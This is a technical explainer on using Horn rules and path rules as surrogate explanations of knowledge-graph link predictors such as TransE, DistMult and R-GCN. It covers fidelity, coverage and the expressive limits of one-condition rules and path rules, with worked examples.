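# Horn rules as explanations of black-box predictors: what short rules and path rules can and cannot express

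## Link predictors, Horn rules and surrogate explanations

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about named things. Each fact has the form p(s, o), where a relation p links a subject s to an object o, as in capital(Italy, Rome). Public graphs such as Wikidata, Freebase and YAGO hold up to billions of facts but still lack many true ones. A link predictor is a model that fills these gaps by scoring candidate facts, and it should score true facts higher than false ones. Most link predictors represent people, places and relations as lists of numbers that a reader cannot interpret, so a user learns what the model predicts but not why. Since 2015 researchers have tried to explain the predictions by mining the model's outputs for if-then rules, mostly Horn rules, which infer one fact from one or more others. How much these rules can convey depends on the rule language, which is the set of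 rule shapes that the mining program may consider.

Many facts in early benchmark data came in inverse pairs, such as hyponym(feline, cat) and hypernym(cat, feline), so a model could score well by learning little more than to reverse a known link. Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, argues that a readable rule mined from the models, such as hyponym(x, y) ⇒ hypernym(y, x), could have exposed this flaw in advance.

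### A small graph

Take a graph about four people, two cities, two countries and two languages.

| Person | bornIn | speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lisbon | Portuguese |
| Ben | London | English |
| Carla | Lisbon | English |
| Dev | London | (nothing recorded) |

Four more facts connect the cities to the languages: inCountry(Lisbon, Portugal), inCountry(London, UK), officialLang(Portugal, Portuguese) and officialLang(UK, English).

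Ten entities and four relations allow 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 possible facts, and the graph contains eleven of them. Nearly all the others are nonsense, like speaks(Lisbon, Ben), but Dev presumably speaks some language, and Carla may well speak Portuguese too. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from the graph is therefore not assumed to be false. Link prediction usually starts from a query with one entity missing. The link predictor looks for the most likely object in speaks(Dev, ?) and the most likely subject in speaks(?, English).

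### How a link predictor scores a fact

An embedding model assigns every entity and every relation a vector and computes a fact's score from the three vectors involved. One of the simplest, TransE, comes from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues' *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It treats a relation as a step through space: for a true fact, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's vector. The score is

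f(p(s, o)) = −‖s + p − o‖,

the distance by which the step misses, with a minus sign so that near misses score high. In two dimensions, suppose that Ana sits at (0.6, 0.8), Portuguese at (0.6, −0.8) and English at (−0.6, −0.8), and that speaks is the step (0, −1.6). Then speaks(Ana, Portuguese) scores 0 and speaks(Ana, English) scores −1.2. Training finds such positions from random starting points. The program takes a true fact, corrupts it by swapping the subject or the object for a random entity, and shifts the vectors so that the true fact's distance becomes smaller than the corrupted one's by a set margin. On a sample of Freebase, Bordes and colleagues used 50 dimensions. Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, doubt that anyone would gain much from an explanation that singled out dimension 28.

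A graph neural network computes an entity's vector from the facts around it. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built one for knowledge graphs, the R-GCN. It works by message passing: in each round, every entity's current vector travels along its links, in both directions, and the network adds up what arrives at each entity. One round replaces the vector h(i) of entity i by

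h′(i) = σ( W₀ h(i) + Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣ h(j) / c(i, r) ).

Here j runs over the neighbours of i under relation r, and Wᵣ is a matrix of learned weights for that relation. W₀ is the matrix applied to the entity's own vector, c(i, r) is a normalising constant such as the number of those neighbours, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, the vector for UK contains information from English. London's vector contains it after two rounds, and Dev's after three. The network can therefore connect Dev with English although no single fact does. The R-GCN scores a fact with the DistMult function, Σₖ s[k]·p[k]·o[k], which multiplies the vectors of subject, relation and object coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products.

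Either way the output is a number, but a rule requires each fact to be true or false. Researchers therefore choose a threshold θ and count a fact as true for the model when f(p(s, o)) ≥ θ. Gusmão and colleagues say that each relation usually gets its own threshold, tuned on held-out data. Galárraga fits a logistic regression that converts scores into probabilities of truth and sets θ at the score where the probability is one half. Changing θ changes which facts count as true, and possibly the rules.

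### Horn rules, support and confidence

An atom is one relation applied to variables or named entities, such as bornIn(x, z). A Horn rule has a body, which joins one or more atoms by "and", and a head, which is a single atom. No atom carries a "not". An example is

bornIn(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, w) ∧ officialLang(w, y) ⇒ speaks(x, y),

or in words: people speak the official language of the country they were born in. Its length is three, the number of body atoms. (Some papers count the head as well, so their "two atoms" means a single condition.) The three atoms form a chain from x to y, which makes it a path rule. Other rules name entities, as in nationality(x, UK) ⇒ speaks(x, English).

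A substitution replaces variables with entities. Replacing x with Ben, z with London, w with UK and y with English turns the body into three facts that the graph contains, so the rule predicts the head, speaks(Ben, English). This works only if every variable in the head also occurs in the body. Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, call rules that meet this condition safe. Without it, a rule might imply only that somebody speaks some language.

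The rule makes four predictions on the small graph: speaks(Ana, Portuguese), speaks(Ben, English), speaks(Carla, Portuguese) and speaks(Dev, English). The graph contains the first two. In *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt define a rule's support as the number of its predictions that the graph contains, here 2. They define its confidence as support divided by the total number of predictions, here 2/4 = 0.5. A prediction that the rule reaches by several routes counts once.

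This confidence counts both misses as errors, even though the graph has no information about Dev's languages. A common alternative, PCA confidence (for "partial completeness assumption"), leaves out people with no recorded languages and assumes that anyone with at least one recorded language has all of them recorded. Dev is then excluded and the rule's confidence is 2/3. Carla still counts against the rule, perhaps wrongly. Ławrynowicz and colleagues concede that the assumption suits birthplaces better than languages. Their own example graph doesn't record that Emmanuel Macron speaks English, so the assumption implies that he doesn't.

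A set of Horn rules is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. A rule fires when the graph contains every fact that its body requires. Because no body atom requires a fact to be absent, added facts can't stop a rule from firing.

Unlike Horn rules, some link predictors can lose a prediction when a fact is added to the graph. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) points out that networks of the R-GCN kind may have negative weights, so a new fact can push a score below the threshold. A rule needs negation to express this. *Rule Learning over Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule that people live where they were born unless there is a record that they migrated. TransE's scores, by contrast, stay fixed after training whatever facts are added to the graph.

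There is still some reason to expect Horn rules to fit an embedding model. Suppose training makes TransE's vector for speaks equal to the sum of its vectors for bornIn, inCountry and officialLang. If the embeddings satisfy the three body facts about a person exactly, they also satisfy the head fact exactly. If each body fact is slightly off, the head's error is at most the sum of the three errors. The model would in effect contain the birthplace rule. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained vectors come close to satisfying this equation.

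### From verdicts to weighted rules

Some explanation methods look for the training facts that most affect the score of a single prediction. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) formalises these methods and distinguishes them from global ones, such as training a readable model, called a surrogate, to behave like the original. Gusmão and colleagues call surrogate training pedagogical, a term from 1990s research on neural networks. The surrogate learns from the black box's answers, without needing access to its internals.

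Galárraga describes the procedure in a general form that also fits the earlier work. It handles one relation at a time, such as speaks. It first collects candidate facts, some from the graph and some corrupted, and labels each according to whether the model scores it above a threshold θ. If speaks(Dev, English) scores above θ, the program records speaksᶠ(Dev, English); if speaks(Dev, Portuguese) scores below θ, it records ¬speaksᶠ(Dev, Portuguese). The superscript f marks these as predictions of the model f, which may or may not be true.

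Next comes the mining. A rule miner searches the graph and the verdicts together for rules that have a verdict as their head, such as

bornIn(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, w) ∧ officialLang(w, y) ⇒ speaksᶠ(x, y).

It treats ¬speaksᶠ as one more relation name, so rules for negative verdicts are still Horn rules. Confidence now measures agreement with the model. If the model accepts all four of the predictions above, the rule has confidence 1.0 on the verdicts, compared with 0.5 on the graph. Missing facts are also much less of a problem, because the predictor returns an explicit "no" where the graph merely lacks a fact. Galárraga had to extend the miner AMIE to use these negative examples, and kept every rule with at least two correct predictions and a precision of at least 10%. These thresholds are low, so much of the sorting is left to the last step.

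In that step the rules become the inputs of a logistic regression. The program turns each candidate fact into a list of numbers, one per rule, based on whether the rule applies to it and on the rule's confidence. It then fits a weight for each rule so that the weighted sum reproduces the model's verdicts as well as possible. The rules and their weights together are the explanation. Betz and colleagues, who use a similar regression to complete graphs directly, write a simpler version in which every rule that predicts the fact t contributes its weight β:

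score(t) = σ( β₀ + Σ βᵣ ), summed over the rules r that predict t.

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β₀ is the score before any rule applies.

Once weighted, the rules no longer work as ordinary logical implications. Suppose β₀ = −1 and the birthplace rule has weight 3. Then speaks(Dev, English) scores σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the surrogate predicts that it is true. Now suppose the surrogate also contains raisedIn(x, Brazil) ⇒ speaks(x, English) with weight −2.5. Adding the fact raisedIn(Dev, Brazil) lowers the score to σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, and the surrogate no longer predicts that Dev speaks English. The surrogate is therefore not monotonic, even though each of its rules is a Horn rule, and anyone who reads the second rule without its weight gets its effect backwards. The negative weight also does not prove that the link predictor treats a Brazilian childhood as evidence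 against English, because regression also assigns negative weights to correct for overlapping rules that would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

A rule read as logic is a much stronger claim. It means that the model predicts the head whenever the body holds. Morris and colleagues call a rule sound for a model if this is true on every possible dataset, so one counterexample shows that the rule is not sound. A rule used as a feature in a weighted sum can have many counterexamples and still have a large weight.

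If all the rule weights are non-negative and the cut-off is fixed, additional facts can never lower a score, so the surrogate is equivalent to a set of Horn rules. Where two rules reach the cut-off only in combination, one longer rule containing both bodies can replace them. A surrogate with thousands of small weights, however, would translate into an enormous number of long rules. Betz and colleagues keep the weights non-negative by squaring the parameters. On the ordinary task of completing a graph, the squared version ranked correct answers slightly better on two of three benchmarks and equally well on the third.

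### Measuring agreement

Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate's outputs match the link predictor's. In the simplest case, it is the share of candidate facts on which the two agree. Accuracy is the degree to which the outputs match the truth, or the part of it recorded in the data. Suppose a predictor accepts speaks(x, English) for ten people, four of whom speak English, and the surrogate is the single rule bornIn(x, z) ⇒ speaks(x, English). If all ten people have a recorded birthplace, the surrogate agrees with the predictor on all of them, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 40%. The rule is a poor theory of who speaks English, but it may be an excellent explanation of the predictor because it shows that the predictor accepts English for anyone at all. Rules can also be more accurate than the predictor and reveal little about it.

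Coverage, the share of predictions or relations for which the miner finds any rule, is worth checking before fidelity. In one of Gusmão and colleagues' experiments on Freebase data, only 54.73% of the examples matched the body of at least one rule. A surrogate gives all the other examples the same output, because only its constant β₀ applies to them. That output can match the predictor's and raise measured fidelity, even though no rule explains the prediction.

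A similar distortion occurs when the predictor accepts or rejects most candidates. If it rejects 95 of 100, a surrogate that rejects everything reaches 95% fidelity. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the probability that the surrogate scores a randomly chosen fact that the predictor accepts higher than a randomly chosen fact that the predictor rejects, with ties counting half. The surrogate that rejects everything gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect imitation gets 1.

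For queries with a missing subject or object, the usual measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks all candidate answers, and the correct one scores 1 divided by its rank. Following Bordes and colleagues, evaluators first remove other answers already known to be true, so that a model isn't penalized for ranking one true answer above another. In an example from Betz and colleagues, the correct answers to two queries rank third and second, so the MRR is (1/3 + 1/2)/2 ≈ 0.42. Link prediction papers use MRR and ROC-AUC to measure accuracy. Galárraga uses both to measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate approximates the predictor, and reports subject and object queries separately because naming one person's nationality is easier than listing a country's citizens.

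Three benchmark graphs recur in this research:

- FB15k-237 consists of general facts from Freebase, with 237 relations, 272,115 training facts and 14,541 entities by Schlichtkrull and colleagues' count (Betz and colleagues give 14,505); its makers removed the mirrored pairs that had made an earlier version too easy.
- WN18RR covers relations between word senses from the dictionary database WordNet, such as "is a broader term for", with 40,559 entities, only 11 relations and 86,835 training facts, again without the mirrored pairs.
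- YAGO3-10 is the part of the YAGO graph whose entities each have at least ten facts, about 123,000 entities with 37 relations and 1.08 million training facts.

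## 2015: the first extracted rules, with one condition each

Researchers extracted rules from neural networks long before anyone tried it on a knowledge graph. Gusmão and colleagues recount that by 1995 the methods fell into two main groups. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's internal parts. For example, if a unit multiplies each of its two on/off inputs, a and b, by 2 and switches on when the total reaches 3, it needs both inputs, so a program can derive the rule "a and b" from the weights. Pedagogical methods train a surrogate on the network's outputs, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1996 when they used a network to label training examples for a decision tree. Eclectic methods combine the two.

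Embeddings make the decompositional route harder because each number in an embedding belongs to an unnamed dimension rather than to a fact. In 2015, Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues took the pedagogical route in *Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models*. They studied a matrix factorization model and knew of no earlier attempt to extract knowledge from one.

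### A matrix of entity pairs

Their black box filled gaps in a large table. Each row stood for a pair of entities, such as (Ana, Lisbon), and each column for a relation. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), which describes the original version of the model from 2013, explains that the columns can be relations from Freebase or phrases collected from news articles, such as "professor at". Known facts fill a few of the cells. The model learns one vector for each row and one for each column, and predicts the fact in a cell with

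P(r(x, y)) = σ( v(x, y) · v(r) ).

The score is a sum of products, as in DistMult, but with two vectors instead of three. σ again maps the score into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike TransE, this model has no vector for Ana. It has separate vectors for the pairs (Ana, Lisbon) and (Ana, Portuguese), and nothing in the formula connects them.

Sánchez and colleagues computed a prediction for every cell and used 0.5 as the threshold for truth. This gave them 39,864 true facts over 4,111 relations, or fewer than ten per relation on average. From these facts they mined only rules of the form b(x, y) ⇒ h(x, y), such as professorAt(x, y) ⇒ employeeAt(x, y). The body and head apply to the same pair in the same order, so each application of a rule involves only one row of the table.

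To choose among the candidates they used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(b, h) = log [ P(b, h) / ( P(b) · P(h) ) ],

which compares how often two relations hold for the same pair with how often they would if they were unrelated. A value of zero means no association. Sánchez and colleagues accepted every rule above 0.1, a threshold they call low, and ended up with 4,086 rules out of almost 17 million possible combinations. This measure is not the same as confidence, because two relations can be strongly associated while the rule between them is often wrong. It is also symmetric: professorAt ⇒ employeeAt gets the same value as its converse, and Sánchez and colleagues do not state how they chose the direction.

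To get predictions to compare with the model's, the program applied the rules to the observed facts, then repeatedly to the conclusions, until nothing new followed. The published examples include play ⇒ win against, play ⇒ lose to, and win against ⇒ victory over. From the single fact that one team played another, these rules imply that the first team won against the second, lost to it and had a victory over it.

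### Rules against a Bayesian network

Sánchez and colleagues trained a second surrogate, a Bayesian network, on the same predictions. The network connects relations with arrows that carry probabilities, which a plain rule does not show. The probability that "visit to" holds if "trip to" does is 0.7432, while the probability that "chief in" holds if "official" does is only 0.5765.

Finding the best Bayesian network is NP-hard, and Sánchez and colleagues got nothing useful from approximate searches over more than 4,000 relations. They therefore allowed each relation at most one incoming arrow, which makes the network a tree. A standard algorithm finds the best tree exactly, in time quadratic in the number of relations.

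They treated the factorization model's predictions on test data as the truth and plotted each surrogate's precision (the share of its predictions that the model also makes) against its recall (the share of the model's predictions that it reproduces). The network matched the model much better than the rules. The network was a tree over 4,111 relations, so it had at most 4,110 arrows, about as many as there were rules. Its advantage therefore more likely came from its probabilities and from the way it combines evidence from several neighbouring relations.

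One of the rules, move to ⇒ containedby, pointed to an error that the network did not show. In Freebase, containedby links a place to a larger place around it, so the model apparently inferred from "Ana moved to Lisbon" that Ana is a location inside Lisbon. The network may have lacked this link because the tree restriction allows containedby only one incoming arrow, whereas any number of rules can share a head. The rule alone does not confirm the error, since Sánchez and colleagues concede that, with such a poor match overall, it is unclear how far the rules describe the original model. A developer could check this rule directly by taking the pairs that the model accepts for "move to" and counting how many it also accepts for containedby.

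### What one condition cannot express

Three dimensions are enough for a factorization model to predict that person x votes in country y only if x is a citizen of y and lives there. Let each pair (x, y) have the vector (c, l, 1), where c is 1 if x is a citizen of y, l is 1 if x lives in y, and both are 0 otherwise. Let votesIn have the vector (2, 2, −3). The model then computes σ(2c + 2l − 3), which passes 0.5 only if c and l are both 1. The weights and threshold are the same as in the two-input unit above.

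| Pairs | citizenOf(x, y) | livesIn(x, y) | Score for votesIn(x, y) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | 0.73 | true |
| 10 | yes | no | 0.27 | false |
| 10 | no | yes | 0.27 | false |
| 10 | no | no | 0.05 | false |

The rule citizenOf(x, y) ⇒ votesIn(x, y) makes 20 predictions, and the model agrees with 10 of them. The same is true of livesIn(x, y) ⇒ votesIn(x, y). Both rules have a PMI of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so both would pass the threshold of 0.1. A surrogate with both rules accepts 30 pairs where the model accepts 10, and agrees with the model on only 20 of the 40. A surrogate with no rules, which rejects everything, would agree on 30. The rule with two conditions, citizenOf(x, y) ∧ livesIn(x, y) ⇒ votesIn(x, y), agrees on all 40.

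A Bayesian tree can get this case right even though each of its arrows joins only two relations. Take the tree citizenOf → votesIn → livesIn. Half of the citizens vote. All voters are residents, and so are a third of the non-voters. For a resident citizen, Bayes' rule gives the probability of voting as

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75,

and for everyone else it gives 0. The tree therefore reproduces all 40 verdicts. So would a logistic regression over the two one-condition rules, with a weight of 2 for each and a constant of −3. In both cases the numbers do the work of the missing "and". The 2015 rules had no numbers attached when they made predictions, and Sánchez and colleagues themselves blame their "deterministic, brittle nature" for the poor match.

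Even with numbers, the 2015 rules could not include an intermediate entity. The birthplace rule from the small graph has three conditions, which link Dev to London, London to the UK and the UK to English. Its conclusion, speaks(Dev, English), concerns a fourth pair, so expressing it requires a path rule. The 2015 rules also could not name specific entities, which excludes nationality(x, UK) ⇒ speaks(x, English). Nor could they swap subject and object, which excludes hyponym(x, y) ⇒ hypernym(y, x), the one-condition rule that would have exposed the mirrored facts in early benchmarks.

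Some of these gaps matter less for this black box. If the table has no entry for the pair (Dev, English), the factorization model has learned nothing about that pair and can't infer Dev's language from a birthplace either. The model works row by row, so rules that stay within a row suit it. TransE and the R-GCN use the same vector for Dev in every fact about Dev, so these rules would probably miss much more of what they do. Galárraga later complained that no rule-based explanation of an embedding model had yet made full use of Horn rules.

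### The case for short rules

Sánchez and colleagues judged explanations by readability as well as by how closely they match the model, because a copy of the factorization model would match it perfectly and explain nothing. They thought the rules were clearly more readable than their Bayesian tree, though the tree was the better match. The tree gives a useful overview of which relations influence which, but its probability tables are hard to interpret in detail, especially for non-experts. Anyone who knows what "move to" and containedby mean can see at once that the rule between them is absurd. In a rule with five conditions, a reader could miss the same absurdity among four sensible ones.

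For debugging, a list of rules does not have to match the model closely. It only has to contain some real errors, because the developer can check each suspicious rule against the model and discard the false alarms. But reading all 4,086 rules at ten seconds each would take more than eleven hours.

The usual statistical argument for short rules, given in Fürnkranz's (2024) slides on interpretable rule learning, is that they are more general and therefore more reliable, because the training data would have had more chances to refute them. This has some force with fewer than ten true facts per relation, since a second condition could leave only two or three examples. A second condition also makes the search much larger, because two conditions about the same pair allow almost 35 billion combinations of 4,111 relations, roughly 2,000 times as many as one condition.

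Fürnkranz himself rejects the general preference for short rules. He argues that longer rules often cover just as many examples, in which case short rules lose their statistical advantage, and that longer rules are in many cases more intuitive. The voting example supports both points. The two-condition rule covers every pair that the model accepts, and "resident citizens vote" is easier to understand than two rules that are each wrong half the time.

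### Decision trees and recommendations

In December 2015, a workshop paper by Sánchez Carmona and Riedel, *Extracting Interpretable Models from Matrix Factorization Models*, again applied the pedagogical approach to matrix factorization, this time adding decision trees. Sánchez Carmona lists the products of the two 2015 papers as rules, Bayesian networks and decision trees, and describes their purpose as explaining how the model arrived at incorrect predictions. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, so the route to a prediction can combine several conditions, such as "citizen? yes; resident? yes". It can also depend on a "no", which a Horn rule cannot. Gusmão and colleagues regard this paper as the closest predecessor of their own work on knowledge graphs. They add that its setting avoided two difficulties of large graphs: constructing the features that rules are built from, and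 choosing which of the billions of possible facts to query the model about.

Peake and Wang (2018), in *Explanation Mining*, took the approach to recommender systems. Their black box was also a matrix factorization, with users and items in place of entity pairs and relations. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) describes the design. For each user, the items that go into the model and the items that it recommends together form one "transaction", and a program mines the transactions of all users for association rules, which the user sees as "Because you watched X, we recommend Y". In the notation of Horn rules this is

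watched(u, X) ⇒ recommendedᶠ(u, Y).

The rule names two particular films and has one variable, the user, whereas the 2015 rules had two variables and named nothing in particular. Association rules also come with a confidence, and their condition can combine several items with "and".

Coba, Confalonieri and Zanker (2022) describe how the rules become explanations in *recoXplainer*, a software library that reimplements the method. The program keeps the rules whose condition the user has already met and whose conclusion is new to the user. It sorts them by support, confidence or lift, and the conclusions of the top rules become the explainable items. Lift is a rule's confidence divided by the share of all transactions that contain its conclusion, Y. PMI is the logarithm of lift, so Sánchez and colleagues had in effect selected their rules by lift.

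Peake and Wang report high fidelity on an industry dataset, with no loss of predictive accuracy. They define fidelity as the percentage of the model's recommended items that the rules can also recommend. If the model suggests ten films and the rules can recommend eight of them, fidelity is 80%. This measure is closer to recall than to overall agreement, so rules that recommended the entire catalogue would score 100% if nothing limited the length of their list. Coba and colleagues warn that a surrogate can usually reproduce only some of the black box's decisions and leaves the rest unexplained.

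A high score would not show that the model used the film named in the rule. If a recommender ignores what people have watched and offers everyone the same popular film, every rule that ends in that film has a confidence of 1, but "because you watched X" is always false. Lift would reveal this problem, since it equals 1 for all these rules, but an association can also arise because the same people tend to like both films. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, object to association rules for this reason and because two users with overlapping histories get the same explanation for the same item. They instead replace items in one user's history with others, run the recommender again and estimate which of the original items caused the recommendation. In their experiments, the resulting rules explained the recommenders' behaviour more effectively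 than association rules did. The method gives no explanation when no item in the user's history is a likely cause.

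## 2015 to 2019: path rules and what a path cannot say

Path rules can include the intermediate entities that one-condition rules lack. In *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014, presented in 2015), Yang, Yih and colleagues obtained path rules from an embedding model by combining its relation representations, without searching the graph for paths.

### Multiplying relations

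The same paper introduced DistMult, the simplest bilinear model. A bilinear model gives each relation a matrix M and scores a fact as sᵀMo. DistMult requires M to be diagonal, so a single vector describes each relation.

Suppose that every entity vector has length 1, that multiplying it by M preserves this length, and that true facts score about 1. Two vectors of length 1 have a product of 1 only if they are identical. So if relation B₁ links a to b, then aᵀM₁ ≈ bᵀ, and if B₂ links b to c, then bᵀM₂ ≈ cᵀ. Putting the two together gives

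aᵀM₁M₂ ≈ cᵀ.

The product M₁M₂ therefore behaves like the matrix of a new relation, "B₁ and then B₂". If the matrix of some relation H is close to this product, the path rule B₁(x, z) ∧ B₂(z, y) ⇒ H(x, y) should hold in the model. TransE adds relation vectors instead of multiplying matrices.

In two dimensions, let DistMult represent bornIn by (0.5, 2) and inCountry by (2, 1.5). Their elementwise product is (1, 3). If nationality is (1.1, 2.9), its distance from the product is only 0.14, so "born in a city in that country" is a good candidate for a nationality rule. If speaks is (3, 0.5), the distance is 3.2 and the candidate rule for speaks fails. The example breaks the assumption that the matrices preserve the length of every vector, since a diagonal matrix does this only if its diagonal entries are all 1 or −1. Yang and colleagues concede that their assumptions may not hold in practice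 but report that the method still works surprisingly well.

Their program, EmbedRule, takes one head relation at a time and lists the sequences of relations that could lead from its subjects to its objects. A sequence qualifies only if the objects of each relation overlap with the subjects of the next. EmbedRule keeps up to 100 sequences closest to the head relation, drops those beyond a fixed distance, and cuts the remaining list at the largest jump in distance. On a version of Freebase with 373 relations, it reduced 60,020 sequences of two relations to about 3,900 rules, and 2.16 million sequences of three to about 2,000. With the embeddings already trained, this took 2 minutes for sequences of two and 20 minutes for sequences of three.

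Yang and colleagues compared these rules with those of AMIE, which searches the graph itself and took 9 minutes to find rules with up to two conditions. Of the 46,975 two-condition rules AMIE found, only 3,952 were path rules of the kind EmbedRule looks for. AMIE also allows rules whose two conditions apply to the same pair of entities, such as the rule that resident citizens vote.

Among path rules, those from DistMult and the other bilinear models predicted held-out facts more precisely than AMIE's did. All the bilinear models found the rule that a television programme is in the official language of its country of origin, which AMIE missed because too few examples in the graph supported it. TransE, which adds relation embeddings, did worse than the bilinear models, which multiply them. For example, it missed DistMult's top-ranked rule for the currency of a film's budget, which derives the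 currency from the region of the film's distributor.

For rules with three conditions, full matrices beat DistMult on the first 1,000 predictions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to DistMult's use of diagonal matrices. Diagonal matrices give the same product in either order, so DistMult's composition cannot distinguish a spouse's mother from a mother's spouse. A type check doesn't help, since both are people.

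The comparison with AMIE measured how accurately these rules predict facts, not how often DistMult agrees with them, so it does not show how well they explain DistMult. EmbedRule's final ranking also uses each rule's confidence on the graph, so the top rules reflect the data as well as the model. One published rule infers that a film is in the language spoken by a friend of one of its actors. This could be a pattern in Freebase, in DistMult's predictions, or in both. The program also required all relations in a rule to differ, so its rules could not express transitivity, one of the properties that Galárraga would like explanations to verify.

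### XKE: paths as evidence for a verdict

Gusmão and colleagues measured fidelity directly. Their method, XKE, treats TransE as a black box and uses paths as the inputs of a surrogate. To explain a candidate fact such as religion(x, y), it runs random walks from both x and y. Where two walks meet, it joins them into a path and records the sequence of relations. Each sequence becomes a yes/no feature recording whether such a path was found from x to y. A logistic regression for each relation then weights these features. Paths could have at most four relations and follow links backwards, which the superscript ⁻¹ marks.

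The two variants of XKE differ in which facts they use to build paths. XKE-TRUE uses observed facts, which in these experiments are the same ones that trained TransE. XKE-PRED uses facts that TransE accepts, so it tests whether the model's predictions are consistent with one another. Finding all the accepted facts would mean querying 73 billion possible facts on one of the datasets. The program instead starts from the training facts, simultaneously replaces the subject and object with their nearest neighbours in the vector space, and keeps the facts that TransE accepts. With seven neighbours per entity, counting the entity itself, the resulting graph had 2.66 million facts, about eight times as many as the observed graph.

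The experiments used FB13, a part of Freebase with 13 relations such as religion and cause of death, and NELL186, which has 186 relations but only 31,134 training facts. The table shows XKE-PRED with five neighbours. The last column follows from the three before it and is not in the paper.

| Dataset and variant | Examples with a path | Fidelity, all examples | Fidelity with a path | Fidelity without a path |
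|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB13, observed facts | 54.73% | 73.26% | 80.52% | about 64.5% |
| FB13, predicted facts | 37.88% | 74.36% | 85.74% | about 67.4% |
| NELL186, observed facts | 50.01% | 86.55% | 87.02% | about 86.1% |
| NELL186, predicted facts | 45.57% | 74.94% | 83.07% | about 68.1% |

When the program finds no path, its prediction depends only on the constant β₀. On NELL186 with observed facts, these predictions match TransE's almost as often as those based on rules. Half of the overall figure of 86.55% comes from examples that no rule explains, so it supports path rules less strongly than it appears to.

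The constant probably does well because a randomly corrupted fact rarely has a path between its two entities, so the absence of a path is a sign that TransE will reject the fact. "Reject if nothing connects x and y" may describe the model's behaviour fairly, but no Horn rule can state it because its condition is the absence of a path. The constants are also hard to interpret. Two published explanations for religion have constants of 1.017 and −0.698, even though the method fits one regression per relation. A candidate without a path would score 0.73 and pass with the first constant, but score 0.33 and fail with the second.

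Gusmão and colleagues expected XKE-PRED to match TransE better, since its graph comes from TransE. On FB13 it did match better on the examples where it found a path, but it found paths for fewer examples, even though its graph had eight times as many facts. They suspect that TransE's predictions are inconsistent with one another.

Fidelity and accuracy also differ on NELL186. The surrogate trained on TransE's classifications agreed with TransE on 86.55% of the facts but classified 89.10% correctly, compared with 86.40% for TransE itself. Path rules trained on the true labels reached 90.41%. The rules evidently picked up regularities of the graph that TransE only partly captures. Gusmão and colleagues sensibly recommend using the rules for prediction in such a case, but their higher accuracy is a reason to replace the black box and does little to explain how it works.

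Some of the explanations are convincing. TransE predicts that Francis II of the Two Sicilies was a Roman Catholic, and the surrogate gives his parents' religion a weight of 2.456 and his spouse's religion weights of 1.946 and 1.913, one for each direction of the spouse link. The explanation for the rejected claim that Ralph Randles Stewart was a Mormon has only one path, "gender, gender⁻¹, religion", with a weight of −0.788. This path means that someone of the same gender is a Mormon. XKE-PRED supports Hypatia's profession as a scientist with a weight of 3.746 for the path "cause of death, profession". The graph of TransE's predictions gives her cause of death the profession of scientist.

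Some explanations contain too many rules to read comfortably. With observed facts, explanations averaged 2.29 rules on FB13 but 105.30 on NELL186. At ten seconds a rule, a reader would need more than seventeen minutes to read an average NELL186 explanation for a single prediction.

Members of the same São Paulo group continued to use paths. In *Explaining Completions Produced by Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, Ruschel, Gusmao and colleagues (2019) explained predictions by "sequences of predicates", which are paths. Galárraga groups this work with the global explanations, which fit one set of constant-free rules to the whole graph. Ruschel's dissertation, *Explaining automatic answers generated from knowledge base embedding models* (2022), describes its contribution as an improvement to an existing explanation method. In *Explaining answers generated by knowledge graph embeddings*, Ruschel,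 Gusmao and Cozman (2024) still build rules from paths in the input graph, using contextual and heuristic cues to search for them. Outside this group, Sun, Shi and Tong also explain link predictors with path rules in *eXpath*.

### Two hospitals

Better search would find more paths, but some predictors depend on conditions that no collection of paths can express. Take a predictor that accepts licensedIn(x, y) only if x trained at a hospital in country y and works for that same hospital:

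trainedAt(x, z) ∧ worksFor(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, y) ⇒ licensedIn(x, y).

This is a Horn rule with three conditions, but it isn't a path rule, because two links connect x and z. In the four graphs below, Eva and Flo are doctors, and the hospitals North and South are in Portugal.

| Graph | Eva trained at | Eva works for | Flo trained at | Flo works for | licensedIn(Eva, Portugal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
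| 1 | North | North | (not in graph) | (not in graph) | true |
| 2 | North | South | (not in graph) | (not in graph) | false |
| 3 | North | North | South | South | true |
| 4 | North | South | South | North | false |

In graph 1, two paths lead from Eva to Portugal without visiting any entity twice: trainedAt followed by inCountry, and worksFor followed by inCountry. Graph 2 has the same two sequences, once each. A surrogate built on such paths therefore receives identical inputs for both graphs and computes σ(β₀ + β₁ + β₂) both times, whatever the weights are. The predictor gives the two graphs different verdicts, so the surrogate must be wrong about one of them. Counting the paths or replacing the regression with a decision tree or a neural network would not help, since any function gives the same output for the same input.

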